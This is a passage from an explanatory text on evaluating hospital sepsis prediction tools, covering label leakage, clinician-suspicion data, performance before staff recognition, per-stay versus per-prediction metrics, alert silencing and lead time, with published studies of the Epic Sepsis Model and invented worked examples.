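The tool alerted four hours before this patient met the definition of sepsis, but the doctor had recognised the problem five hours before that point, an hour ahead of the tool. If the hospital had recorded the onset of sepsis a day later, the tool's lead time over the event would have grown by 24 hours, with no change in the alert.

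Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can have an AUROC of 1 and a long lead time over the disease even if every alert comes after the doctors have acted.

Label leakage occurs when predictors carry information about the outcome that would be unavailable or useless when the prediction is needed. These are separate faults, so fixing one may leave the other.

### Information that did not exist yet

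Diagnosis codes are a clear example because coders assign them after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The AUROC was about 0.97, higher than that of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of information.

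The codes with the most weight included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Predicting death doesn't help once a patient has a code for brain death, and that code isn't available on the first day of the stay, when a prediction might be useful.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs. MIMIC's documentation warns against this. The researchers suspect that studies of private hospital data are at least as bad, but they could not check.

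Some codes are safe to use, such as those from earlier admissions. If a patient was in hospital with diabetes last year, the staff know about it on arrival. The "present on admission" marks that American hospitals add to diagnoses can't be used to pick out safe codes. Coders add the marks after assigning the codes, so the marks have the same fault as the codes.

Leaks can also come from how researchers choose which part of each patient's record to use. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common case, in which the data for patients with sepsis run from admission to onset, while the data for everyone else run from admission to discharge. A model can then learn that anything typical of the last days in hospital, such as coming off a ventilator, means no sepsis. Clinicians at the bedside don't yet know which patients are close to discharge.

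The remedy is to rebuild the record as it stood each time the tool made a prediction. If a nurse draws blood at 1 p.m. and the result reaches the record at 2.15 p.m., a 2 p.m. prediction must not use it, even though the database may list the result under 1 p.m. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item. They also want every paper to state when each kind of predictor becomes available.

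### Information that came from clinicians' suspicion

Freezing the record at 2 p.m. does not exclude the lactate order, which the doctor placed at 1 p.m. Using the order was legitimate, but the doctor placed it because they were already worried.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, use the term clinician-initiated data for data that reflect a doctor's decisions, such as ordering an unusual test, rather than the state of the patient's body. The decision to order a test can be more informative than the result, because a doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night usually has a reason. They cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to be alive three years later than patients whose counts were normal but came from blood taken at an unusual time.

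To find out how much a model can learn from such data, they used billing records for 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The records listed what staff had ordered and done on the first calendar day, along with facts such as age, insurance and type of admission, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The table compares the resulting models' AUROCs with those of published models that had used full records from two hospitals.

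| Outcome | Billing data only | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing models came close even though a patient admitted at 11.30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of data. The comparison is rough because the patients were different. Doctors' decisions also don't account for all of the 0.89, as age and the details of the admission already gave the models much of their accuracy. But the figures are a useful benchmark. A hospital that buys a tool that predicts death with an AUROC of 0.90 may learn little from it that the staff haven't already expressed in their orders.

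Such a tool could still help a manager plan beds and staffing, because the manager hasn't seen the patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues object only to using it to guide decisions about individual patients.

When a tool relies on doctors' suspicion, its accuracy also depends on how good that suspicion is. Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two groups of clinicians who treat equal numbers of patients, half of whom have the disease. One group's orders are right 90% of the time and the other's 60%. A model trained on both groups, with the order as its only input, gives every patient with an order a 75% risk, when the true risk is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. The model is less accurate for the clinicians who need more help, and a hospital with more of them will get worse predictions from the same software.

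The worst case is a patient whose illness nobody suspects. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) describes an "awareness deadlock", in which a doctor sees no reason to order a test, the software treats the missing test as a sign of low risk, and the low score reassures the doctor. The paper quotes the developers of a sepsis model with an AUROC above 0.9, who replaced missing values with −9,999 because this performed better than other methods. A patient without a lactate test therefore had a lactate value of −9,999, which in effect marked the patient as one no doctor was worried about.

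Prasad and colleagues tried to build a model without this weakness. Using only what nurses record for nearly every patient on arrival in the emergency department, such as age, blood pressure and temperature, it had an AUROC of 0.77. Adding three yes-or-no questions and any major long-term illness raised this to 0.83, although researchers got the answers from charts, not from nurses at a busy front desk. Both figures are unimpressive next to 0.9, but they measure performance before anyone has ordered a test. The researchers suggest that such a model would be best used to prompt a lactate test or an early recheck of vital signs.

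### How to run the test

An evaluator with old records can check a tool's performance before recognition in five steps.

1. List the times at which the tool made predictions, and freeze the record at each one.
2. Choose a recognition proxy, an event in the record which suggests that staff already suspected the condition. For sepsis it is usually the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture, whichever comes first. Make this choice before looking at any results.
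3. Decide how to treat patients who never had such an order, and orders that a protocol generates for everyone with a fever.
4. Drop every prediction made after the proxy, or after the patient met the definition of sepsis if that came first. Recalculate the AUROC, sensitivity, PPV and calibration, and report how many patients with and without sepsis remain.
5. Repeat the test with other proxies.

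Every proxy for when a doctor first suspects the problem has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues point out that a doctor's note of suspicion is the most direct evidence, but doctors write such notes late or not at all. Test orders have clear times but may be routine. An antibiotic order shows a definite decision, so it usually comes some time after the first suspicion.

The statement of use helps the evaluator choose the cut-off. If the alert is meant to prompt the first blood tests, the cut-off should be the earliest order of any kind. If it is meant to speed up antibiotics, the antibiotic order is the fairer cut-off, because a patient who has had cultures but no antibiotics can still benefit, for example when the doctor is busy with someone else and has not read the lactate result.

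The same method works over much longer periods. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* describes a model built from Brazilian public health records. For each patient with heart failure, the researchers removed all data from the 12 months before the first diagnosis code, because tests and visits in that year might already have been part of the investigation. As a result, the study does not show how accurate the model is for patients in the last year before diagnosis, when symptoms may be getting worse.

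### The first Epic Sepsis Model before treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues applied this test to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They excluded patients who arrived with sepsis or whose treatment began before their first vital signs were recorded.

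The proxy for clinicians recognising sepsis was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. A lactate test was the first order in nearly half of the cases.

For each hospitalisation, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off point, and they repeated this for three cut-offs. PPV and sensitivity were calculated at the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

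| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row is no use at the bedside because it includes scores from after sepsis began. The 0.62 in the middle row is close to the 0.63 from the university's 2021 validation, which covered some of the same period. The bottom row is the one that matters for an early warning. Before staff had ordered anything, the tool ranked patients no better than chance, and about one in 20 of its flags was correct.

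The tool flagged about 2,980 of the 3,766 sepsis cases at some point in the stay, but only about 750 of them before staff had placed an order or the patient had met the criteria. In roughly three-quarters of the flagged cases, the flag came too late to count as an early warning.

The AUROC depended somewhat on the proxy for clinicians' recognition of sepsis, but none of the values would justify an alert. It was 0.53 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first blood culture, and 0.61 when they used the first order for fluids as the cut-off. But only 29% of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came at about the time they met the sepsis criteria, so that cut-off removed few predictions. The AUROC was 0.49 with the first diagnostic order (lactate or culture) as the cut-off, and 0.55 with the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids).

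Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The first version did use antibiotic orders as a predictor. The same article mistakenly presents the AUROC of 0.87 as how often the tool correctly identifies a high-risk patient. Even with every prediction included, five out of six patients the tool flagged did not have sepsis.

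### Why the drop does not measure clinicians' contribution

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 as the part of the tool's accuracy that depended on doctors having already recognised sepsis. Dropping the later predictions also changes which patients and moments are in the test, how common sepsis is among them, and how far ahead the tool has to predict. Any of these changes can move the AUROC.

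Suppose that 100 of the invented hospital's 300 sepsis patients arrive so obviously ill that a nurse takes cultures before the tool has produced a score. The test has to exclude these patients because it has no earlier prediction for them, yet they would probably have been the easiest cases to rank. A model that used only temperature and blood pressure, and so took no information from clinicians' orders, would look worse without them.

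To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before any sign of treatment. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The 0.06 difference may be roughly how much orders helped Epic's model, but this is uncertain because worried nurses also take vital signs more often.

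Epic's model also had less data early on. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers divided the patients into five groups by how much data they had. The model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

The length of the observation period also matters. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, and the first order usually came even earlier. The median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. A patient who never had sepsis or any of the orders therefore had days to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis might have had an hour or two. This could explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical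 Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) object to per-stay AUROCs partly because these compare periods of different lengths.

Whatever caused the fall, a nurse who got the first version's alerts before anyone had ordered a test would have found sepsis in only about 5% of the patients it flagged. It is unclear how much of the fall comes from doctors' judgement, but that matters more to a developer who wants to fix the model than to a hospital deciding whether to use it.

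### The second version before recognition

The second version did much better on a similar test. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. They first measured performance up to the time each patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, and then up to the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture, if that came earlier.

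| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before recognition | Median lead time over sepsis | Median lead time over recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by at most 0.03, but in Oregon the lead time shrank by two-thirds. A hospital that quoted the 10.3 hours would therefore have counted hours in which staff were already acting. A quarter of the correctly flagged patients there had no lead time over clinicians' recognition of the problem. At Emory the median lead time was 1.4 hours, which might be enough to give antibiotics earlier if someone responds at once.

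These lead times apply only to the 60% of sepsis cases that the tool caught at the chosen threshold, and even 60% overstates how many it caught. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If the excluded patients count as missed, the tool caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, where 30% were excluded.

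The study design may also have made the tool look more accurate than it was. Staff could see the new model's alerts, and an alert could have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert could have made a patient more likely to meet it. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this did not happen often. They also point out that all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version.

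The definition also excludes patients who were never treated for infection, so the study's Sepsis-3 cases include none that staff missed altogether. An alert might have helped those patients most, but the records can't show whether the tool would have flagged them.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of visible alerts by hiding the scores from staff, and they applied Kamran and colleagues' method to the second version at Mass General Brigham. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they dropped predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order. This offers little reassurance, because their study defines Sepsis-3 onset as the first culture or antibiotic, so there were almost no predictions to drop. Under SEP-1, which does not define onset by those orders, the AUROC fell slightly.

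In a stricter check, Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise with prevalence, increased from 0.24 to 0.38. This increase probably came from a change in the patients, since having less information can't have made the tool more precise. Doctors order lactate tests for sicker people, who are harder to tell apart and more often have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues concluded that performance did not degrade significantly before recognition, which fits their culture and antibiotic results better than their lactate result.

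The second version therefore does seem to have some ability to identify sepsis before staff act, at least by the proxies that researchers have tried. It is hard to say how much better it is at this than the first version, because the two studies had such different patients. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while Wong and colleagues included emergency visits, and at Emory and MetroHealth the median stay for patients without sepsis was about five hours. As at Mass General Brigham, short emergency visits probably raised the AUROC. But when Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients, the second did better at all four sites, and its advantage also held before recognition.

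Nor does the result show that the second version ignores what clinicians do. Its inputs still include medications and procedures.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Yang and colleagues argue that each claim about a tool needs its own kind of evidence. Their scheme, slightly simplified, looks like this.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The tool predicts an event in the record | Good performance on that event, under the same conditions of care |
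| It predicts the event before staff suspect it | Good performance on predictions before a stated proxy, repeated with other proxies |
| It does so at another hospital | A test at that hospital, where the same inputs are available at the same stage |
| It notices that a patient is getting worse before staff do | An independent judgement of when the change became recognisable, and alerts that fall between that time and the proxy |
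| It benefits patients | A comparison of care with and without the tool |

Wong and colleagues' results support the second claim at the four health systems they studied. A salesperson might well make the fourth claim, which is much harder to prove. A patient who develops sepsis at 6 p.m. may have looked well at 2 p.m., and an alert then would be a forecast. To show that the tool detected a problem, an evaluator must establish that the problem was already present at the time of the alert.

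Yang and colleagues propose having clinicians read each patient's record as it stood at a series of times and decide, for each time, whether the patient had visibly departed from the expected course. Their example is the third morning after pancreatic surgery. Reviewers see only the observations, drain fluid results and blood results available by 6 a.m., and don't know who later had a leak. Patients with and without complications are mixed together.

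Suppose the reviewers see nothing wrong at 6 a.m. and a clear problem at 10 a.m., and the ward team orders a scan at 1 p.m. An alert at 11 a.m. would have detected the problem two hours before the team acted. An alert at 5 a.m. would have been a forecast, and one at 8 a.m. could have been either. Reviewing every patient this way would be slow and expensive, so the paper proposing this method suggests using a sample chosen in advance. It does not try the method on real data, and experienced reviewers may often disagree about when a problem became visible.

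Even this method uses an order to mark when staff recognised the problem. A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient may take the blood pressure twice as often, ask a colleague to have a look, or ring the doctor before anyone orders a test. The extra readings go into the record, where the tool can use them, but no proxy marks the nurse's unease. The tool's lead time over the first order is therefore likely to overstate how far it was ahead of staff, by an amount we cannot work out from old records.

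An evaluator can get a better idea of what staff already suspect by asking them. The invented hospital compares its watchlist with the 20 patients the sepsis nurse would pick without the score. If the nurse writes down those names at 7 a.m., before seeing the tool's list, the hospital has a dated record of the nurse's suspicions, including any that never led to an order. It can then count how many of the tool's correct picks were not on the nurse's list.

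## Counting alerts as staff would receive them

The Epic Sepsis Model rescores every patient every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days gets nearly 300 scores. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, where stays were much shorter. An evaluator can reduce these scores to one per stay or judge each score separately, and this choice can greatly change how well the tool appears to perform.

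Encounter-level evaluation gives one result per stay.

1. Take all the patient's scores from arrival until sepsis begins, or until discharge if it never does.
2. Keep the highest score.
3. Flag the stay if that score reaches the threshold.
4. Count the flag as correct if the patient went on to develop sepsis during the stay.

Prediction-level evaluation gives one result per score.

1. Choose a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the prediction is meant to reach (the next four hours, for example).
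2. Take every score from before sepsis began, or before discharge.
3. Label a score positive if sepsis began within the horizon, and negative if it did not.
4. Treat every score at or above the threshold as an alert, and count it as correct if its label is positive.

Suppose two patients arrive at the invented hospital at 8 a.m. At 8 p.m., Patient A develops sepsis and Patient B goes home without it. To keep the example short, the tool scores them once an hour. The threshold is 30 and the horizon is four hours.

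| Time | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 12 | 23 |
| 9 a.m. | 18 | 36 (alert) |
| 10 a.m. | 22 | 38 (alert) |
| 11 a.m. | 34 (alert) | 33 (alert) |
| Noon | 41 (alert) | 17 |
| 1 p.m. | 16 | 14 |
| 2 p.m. | 19 | 11 |
| 3 p.m. | 24 | 9 |
| 4 p.m. | 21 | 8 |
| 5 p.m. | 45 (alert) | 7 |
| 6 p.m. | 52 (alert) | 6 |
| 7 p.m. | 28 | 5 |

Per stay, the tool flags both patients, one of them correctly, so its PPV is 50%. Patient A's highest score (52) is above Patient B's (38), so the AUROC is 1.

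When each prediction is counted separately, there are seven alerts. Only those at 5 and 6 p.m. are correct, so the PPV is 29%. Patient A's alerts at 11 a.m. and noon count as false because sepsis was still nine and eight hours away. Patient A's four scores from 4 p.m. onwards now count as positive, and the AUROC compares them with the other 20 scores. The positive score is higher in 67 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

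### The same scores counted both ways

Tuttle and colleagues counted alerts this way for real patients. They ran the second version of Epic's model at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area, on 31,951 hospitalisations between August and October 2024. Of these hospitalisations, which included emergency visits, 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. Staff did not see the scores. The threshold was 25, Epic's recommended starting point.

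For the per-stay analysis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For the per-prediction analysis, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, repeating this every hour starting two hours after admission.

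| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

When they also muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after one fired, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

The 24 false alerts are not 24 separate interruptions, because a patient whose score stays above 25 all afternoon counts as a new alert every hour, and a nurse who had already examined the patient might need only a glance at the later ones. The per-prediction PPV therefore probably overstates the nurse's work, while the per-stay PPV leaves out the repeated alerts.

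Tuttle and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The per-stay method uses the time of sepsis, which nobody at the bedside knows, to decide which of a patient's scores to keep. It also measures sensitivity over an eight-hour window but specificity over the whole stay, and they argue that an AUROC built from the two does not match any real clinical decision. The method discards false alerts that patients with sepsis set off before the eight-hour window. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which gave them little time to set off a false alert.

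An AUROC based on the highest score per stay can overstate a tool's performance in a hospital that counts thousands of short emergency visits, and understate it in an intensive care unit. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. They paired each patient without sepsis with a patient who developed it, and cut the first patient's record at the hour when the second became septic. This per-stay AUROC then rose by 0.08. Before the cut, the patients without sepsis had longer records, and so more opportunities to reach a high score by chance.

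Tuttle and colleagues note that they studied one regional health system and used the general version of the model, which would probably have done better after training on local patients. They excluded a small number of stays with missing or irregular scores, and their definition of sepsis may have missed some cases. They also say that per-prediction results depend on the choice of horizon and are harder to interpret clinically, and that per-stay results may still be useful for some purposes.

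### Comparing patients at the same hour

Other studies of the same model found a much smaller gap between the per-stay and per-prediction AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction, also with an eight-hour horizon. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC at their four sites fell from 0.82–0.92 per stay to 0.75–0.86 per prediction with a four-hour horizon. The gap may be smaller partly because all of these sites had trained the model on their own patients.

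The rest may come from how the researchers calculated the AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues used a time-dependent AUROC, which is the probability that, at a given hour after admission, a patient who will develop sepsis within the horizon scores higher than one who won't. They calculated it for each hour and averaged the results, weighting each hour by the number of patients. The other two studies seem to have pooled all predictions, so a score from one patient's third hour could be compared with a score from another's fourth day.

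Pooling probably makes the task easier. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Scores were also highest early, with 13.6% of predictions reaching the threshold in the first two hours and 1.7% to 2.9% later. A tool can therefore raise its pooled AUROC considerably just by giving higher scores to new arrivals, and staff already know who has just arrived.

Only about 290 cases at Tufts began after the first 12 hours, and they were spread over three days, so the hour-by-hour AUROC for any late hour is based on a few dozen patients at most. This measure also compares the wrong patients for a watchlist. At 7 a.m. the sepsis nurse has to choose between someone admitted an hour ago and someone admitted last week, so the evaluator should compare all the patients on the wards at 7 a.m.

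### How many alerts for one case

The number needed to evaluate is the number of alerts staff must examine to find one true case, or 1 divided by the PPV. Wong and colleagues calculated it per prediction for three horizons. At each site, they used the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, counted per stay.

| Health system | Sepsis within 4 hours | Sepsis within 12 hours | Sepsis later in the stay |
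|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 69 | 35 | 8 |
| Oregon | 60 | 26 | 4 |
| Emory | 24 | 22 | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 43 | 21 | 4 |

The model and its alerts are the same in all three columns, but more of the alerts count as correct over a longer horizon. The choice of horizon can also change which site looks best. Oregon is second worst at four hours and joint best over the whole stay, perhaps because its sepsis patients were in hospital for a median of 11 days, which left plenty of time for an early alert to count as correct.

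The four-hour and 12-hour columns matter most for a bedside alert, because the nurse has to stop other work and examine the patient immediately. The examination is likely to find something only if sepsis is close. Quoting the whole-stay figure would lead nurses to expect one real case in every four to eight alerts, but the 12-hour figure is one in 21 to 35.

Wong and colleagues point out that the whole-stay figure suits a watchlist better, because extra checks over several days can still help a patient who becomes septic on day three. The invented hospital draws up a new list every morning, so a 24-hour horizon would be more exact there.

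These figures count every score above the threshold. Wong and colleagues write that a hospital would have to "manage or silence" 21 to 35 alerts per case, but several of those alerts can come from the same patient. In the invented hospital, staff examine about 7.5 patients per case. If each of the 1,344 flagged patients sets off three alerts on average, staff receive 4,032 alerts, or about 22 per case. Both numbers are worth reporting because a nurse who has seen a patient once may still have to read and dismiss the next two alerts.

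These numbers exclude patients without a usable score, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. They also apply only at the threshold each site used. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, Michigan, which used 14, would have caught fewer than 60% of cases and had fewer alerts, while Emory, which used 37, would have caught more cases and had more alerts.

Published figures for different horizons are hard to compare. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.93 for models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead and 0.89 for models that predicted it within four hours. The two groups contain different models tested on different patients, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the figures do not show either horizon to be better. Do and colleagues varied the horizon for a single model and found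 the opposite pattern, with AUROC generally improving as the horizon got shorter.

### Alert silencing

Most hospitals would not send a nurse a fresh alert every 15 minutes about the same patient. Alert silencing suppresses further alerts on a patient for a set time after one has fired. Applied to the two invented patients, it gives these results:

| Silencing period | Alerts sent | Alerts within 4 hours before sepsis | PPV |
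|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 0 | 0% |

If the tool stays silent for four hours after each alert, Patient A sets off alerts at 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., and Patient B sets off one at 9 a.m. With an eight-hour silence, the 11 a.m. alert blocks further alerts for Patient A until 7 p.m., when the score has dropped to 28. Staff therefore get no alert for the high scores at 5 and 6 p.m.

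Tuttle and colleagues think something like this explains their AUROC of 0.53. Early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and they mask the alerts that come closer to onset. The study's silencing period made this worse because it was as long as the prediction horizon, eight hours. An alert eight and a half hours before onset would count as false and then block all alerts until half an hour before onset.

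However, the early alert may have been useful, even though the analysis counts it as an error. The nurse might have examined Patient A at 11 a.m., found nothing and decided to take the temperature every hour. AUROC is also an awkward measure of silencing, because silencing starts when a score crosses a threshold and AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold. A hospital would learn more from counting the alerts that remain after silencing and how many of them are correct.

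There is some disagreement about whether silencing makes alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it cut the number of alerts substantially but left the PPV low. They say silencing can't improve accuracy. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2021), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, say it often can, without losing any detected events, because it removes repeated false alarms while the first true alarm still gets through.

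Do and colleagues' figures fit Wong's view better. At a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity, the model in Berlin raised 0.74 alarms an hour for each patient with sepsis and 0.55 for each patient without. A four-hour silencing period reduced these to 0.18 and 0.14. Both rates fell to about a quarter, so the share of alarms that came from patients with sepsis hardly changed. The reduction would still matter to staff, who would receive about 67 alarms a day instead of 264 in a unit of 20 patients without sepsis.

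Handler and colleagues could be right about other alarms, particularly where false alarms come in long runs and true ones do not. A hospital can check whether this is true of its own alarm by replaying its scores with several silencing periods. It should also decide what ends the silence early. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, silenced their alarm for 30 minutes at a time, but reset it if the patient's circulation failed and then recovered, so that staff could be warned of a second episode.

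### Lead time

Lead time is easy to inflate, whether the evaluator measures it to the event or to when staff recognise the problem. A tool that alerted staff to every patient on arrival would have the longest possible lead time.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, which used the first version of the model with a threshold of 6. There was an alert in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of these patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, a PPV of 31.4%. That is much better than the 12% in the 2021 study at Michigan.

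But in half of the 2,253 cases, the alert came after sepsis had begun. If those alerts don't count as correct, the PPV is about 16%. Sepsis began within six hours after the alert, the window Epic recommended, in only 550 cases, and counting only those gives a PPV of 7.6%. Staff would therefore find one case in about every three, six or 13 alerts, depending on which alerts the evaluator counts as correct.

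The median lead time was 0 minutes, with an 80% range from 12 hours before sepsis to nearly seven hours after it. The researchers conclude that the alert did little to help doctors identify sepsis. The study covers only the first version. Because the alert was live, it may also have prompted some of the treatment that affected later scores.

The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% within the six-hour window, but that figure excludes the 1,703 sepsis patients whose alert came too early or too late. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to 10%, because the tool gave a timely alert for 550 of the 5,433 sepsis patients.

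The Houston alert appeared only when a member of staff opened the patient's chart. If a score crossed the threshold at 2 p.m. and a doctor first opened the chart at 3.30 p.m., nobody would see the alert for 90 minutes. Studies in silent mode have to measure lead time from when the score crosses the threshold. At Tufts, the median lead time before sepsis was two hours for the 62% of cases that the tool caught, and a quarter of these had 45 minutes or less. Any delay before someone sees the alert shortens that lead time.

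A median lead time covers only the cases the tool caught, and it can include alerts that probably had nothing to do with the event. In Oregon, where Wong and colleagues found a median of 10.3 hours, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients had crossed the threshold more than 81 hours before sepsis began. A high score on Monday may have had little to do with an infection that set in on Thursday, and a nurse who examined the patient on Monday would probably have found no sepsis. Early alerts also lengthen Patient A's lead time, which is nine hours counted from the first alert and three hours counted from the first alert within the horizon.

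Doctors may also prefer a warning a few hours ahead to the earliest possible one. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes ICUGuardian, a system that warns intensive care staff that a patient may soon need treatment. Three intensive care doctors reviewed 46 of its alerts and rated the timing from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest acceptable rating, without knowing which times came from the system and which from the record. Alerts up to six hours before treatment averaged 3.90, compared with 3.61 for the time treatment actually started. Alerts 9 to 12 hours ahead averaged 3.53, and those more than 12 hours ahead averaged 2.73. The test was small, but it suggests that evaluators should report how many alerts fall within a useful window as well as the median warning time.

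### Counting events and alarms separately

Per-prediction figures can hide whether the tool warned about a patient at all. Handler and colleagues imagine two tools that each make ten predictions before every event. One gets all ten right for half of the patients and all ten wrong for the rest. The other gets five of the ten right for every patient. Both have a per-prediction sensitivity of 50%, but the first gives no warning for half of the patients, while the second warns at least once about every patient.

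The same effect helps explain why, in Wong and colleagues' study, the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases per stay had a sensitivity of only 25% to 44% per prediction with a four-hour horizon. Some patients crossed the threshold too early for the horizon, and others stayed above it for only part of the last four hours, so many of their scores counted as misses.

Hyland and colleagues avoided this by counting events for sensitivity and alarms for PPV. They built their model on records from an intensive care unit in Bern, where it estimated every five minutes whether a patient's circulation would fail in the next eight hours. They then defined two measures:

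- Event-based recall is the share of circulatory failures that had at least one alarm in the preceding eight hours, not counting the last five minutes.
- Alarm precision is the share of alarms that had a circulatory failure in the following eight hours.

The system caught 90% of the failures, and it caught 82% over two hours ahead. On average, the first alarm came 2 hours 32 minutes before the failure. The researchers calculated that a doctor who responded to every alarm would check each patient about once every two shifts. Staff can picture that rate more easily than an AUROC of 0.94.

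Alarm precision can still make a tool look better than it is. Even with a 30-minute silence after each alarm, one patient could set off 16 alarms in the eight hours before a single failure, and all 16 would count as correct. Handler and colleagues suggest penalizing repeated alarms. In their example, a hospital committee decides that a repeated true alarm is 20% as harmful as a false one. The tool raises three alarms. One is a useful first warning, one repeats it and one is false. Ordinary precision is 2 out of 3, or 67%. With the committee's weights, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 + 1), or 45%.

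Event-based recall counts an alarm six minutes before the event the same as one six hours before, so *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) also uses the time from the first alarm to the event. The paper reports event-based recall at fixed levels of alarm precision, so that two tools can be compared when the same proportion of their alarms are false.

The invented hospital could do the same for its bedside alert. It might decide that one alert in ten has to be followed by sepsis within 12 hours, find the threshold that meets this target with a four-hour silence, and then count how many of its 300 sepsis patients get at least one alert in the 12 hours before sepsis. It should count only the alerts staff receive, at the time they receive them, and keep patients without a usable score in the 300. Whether one in ten is the right level depends on how much harm a false alert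 does compared with a missed case.

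## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

A hospital that accepts one correct sepsis alert in ten accepts nine false alarms for every patient it correctly identifies. With decision theory, evaluators can express the value of that trade-off as a single number and use it to score the tool.

### The threshold probability

Pauker and Kassirer, two American doctors, set out the reasoning in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Suppose a nurse has to decide whether to assess a patient for sepsis. Call B the benefit of acting when the patient has sepsis, compared with doing nothing. Call H the harm of acting when the patient does not have it, which might be an interruption, needless blood tests and perhaps a course of antibiotics. If the patient's risk is p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when

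p ÷ (1 − p) = H ÷ B

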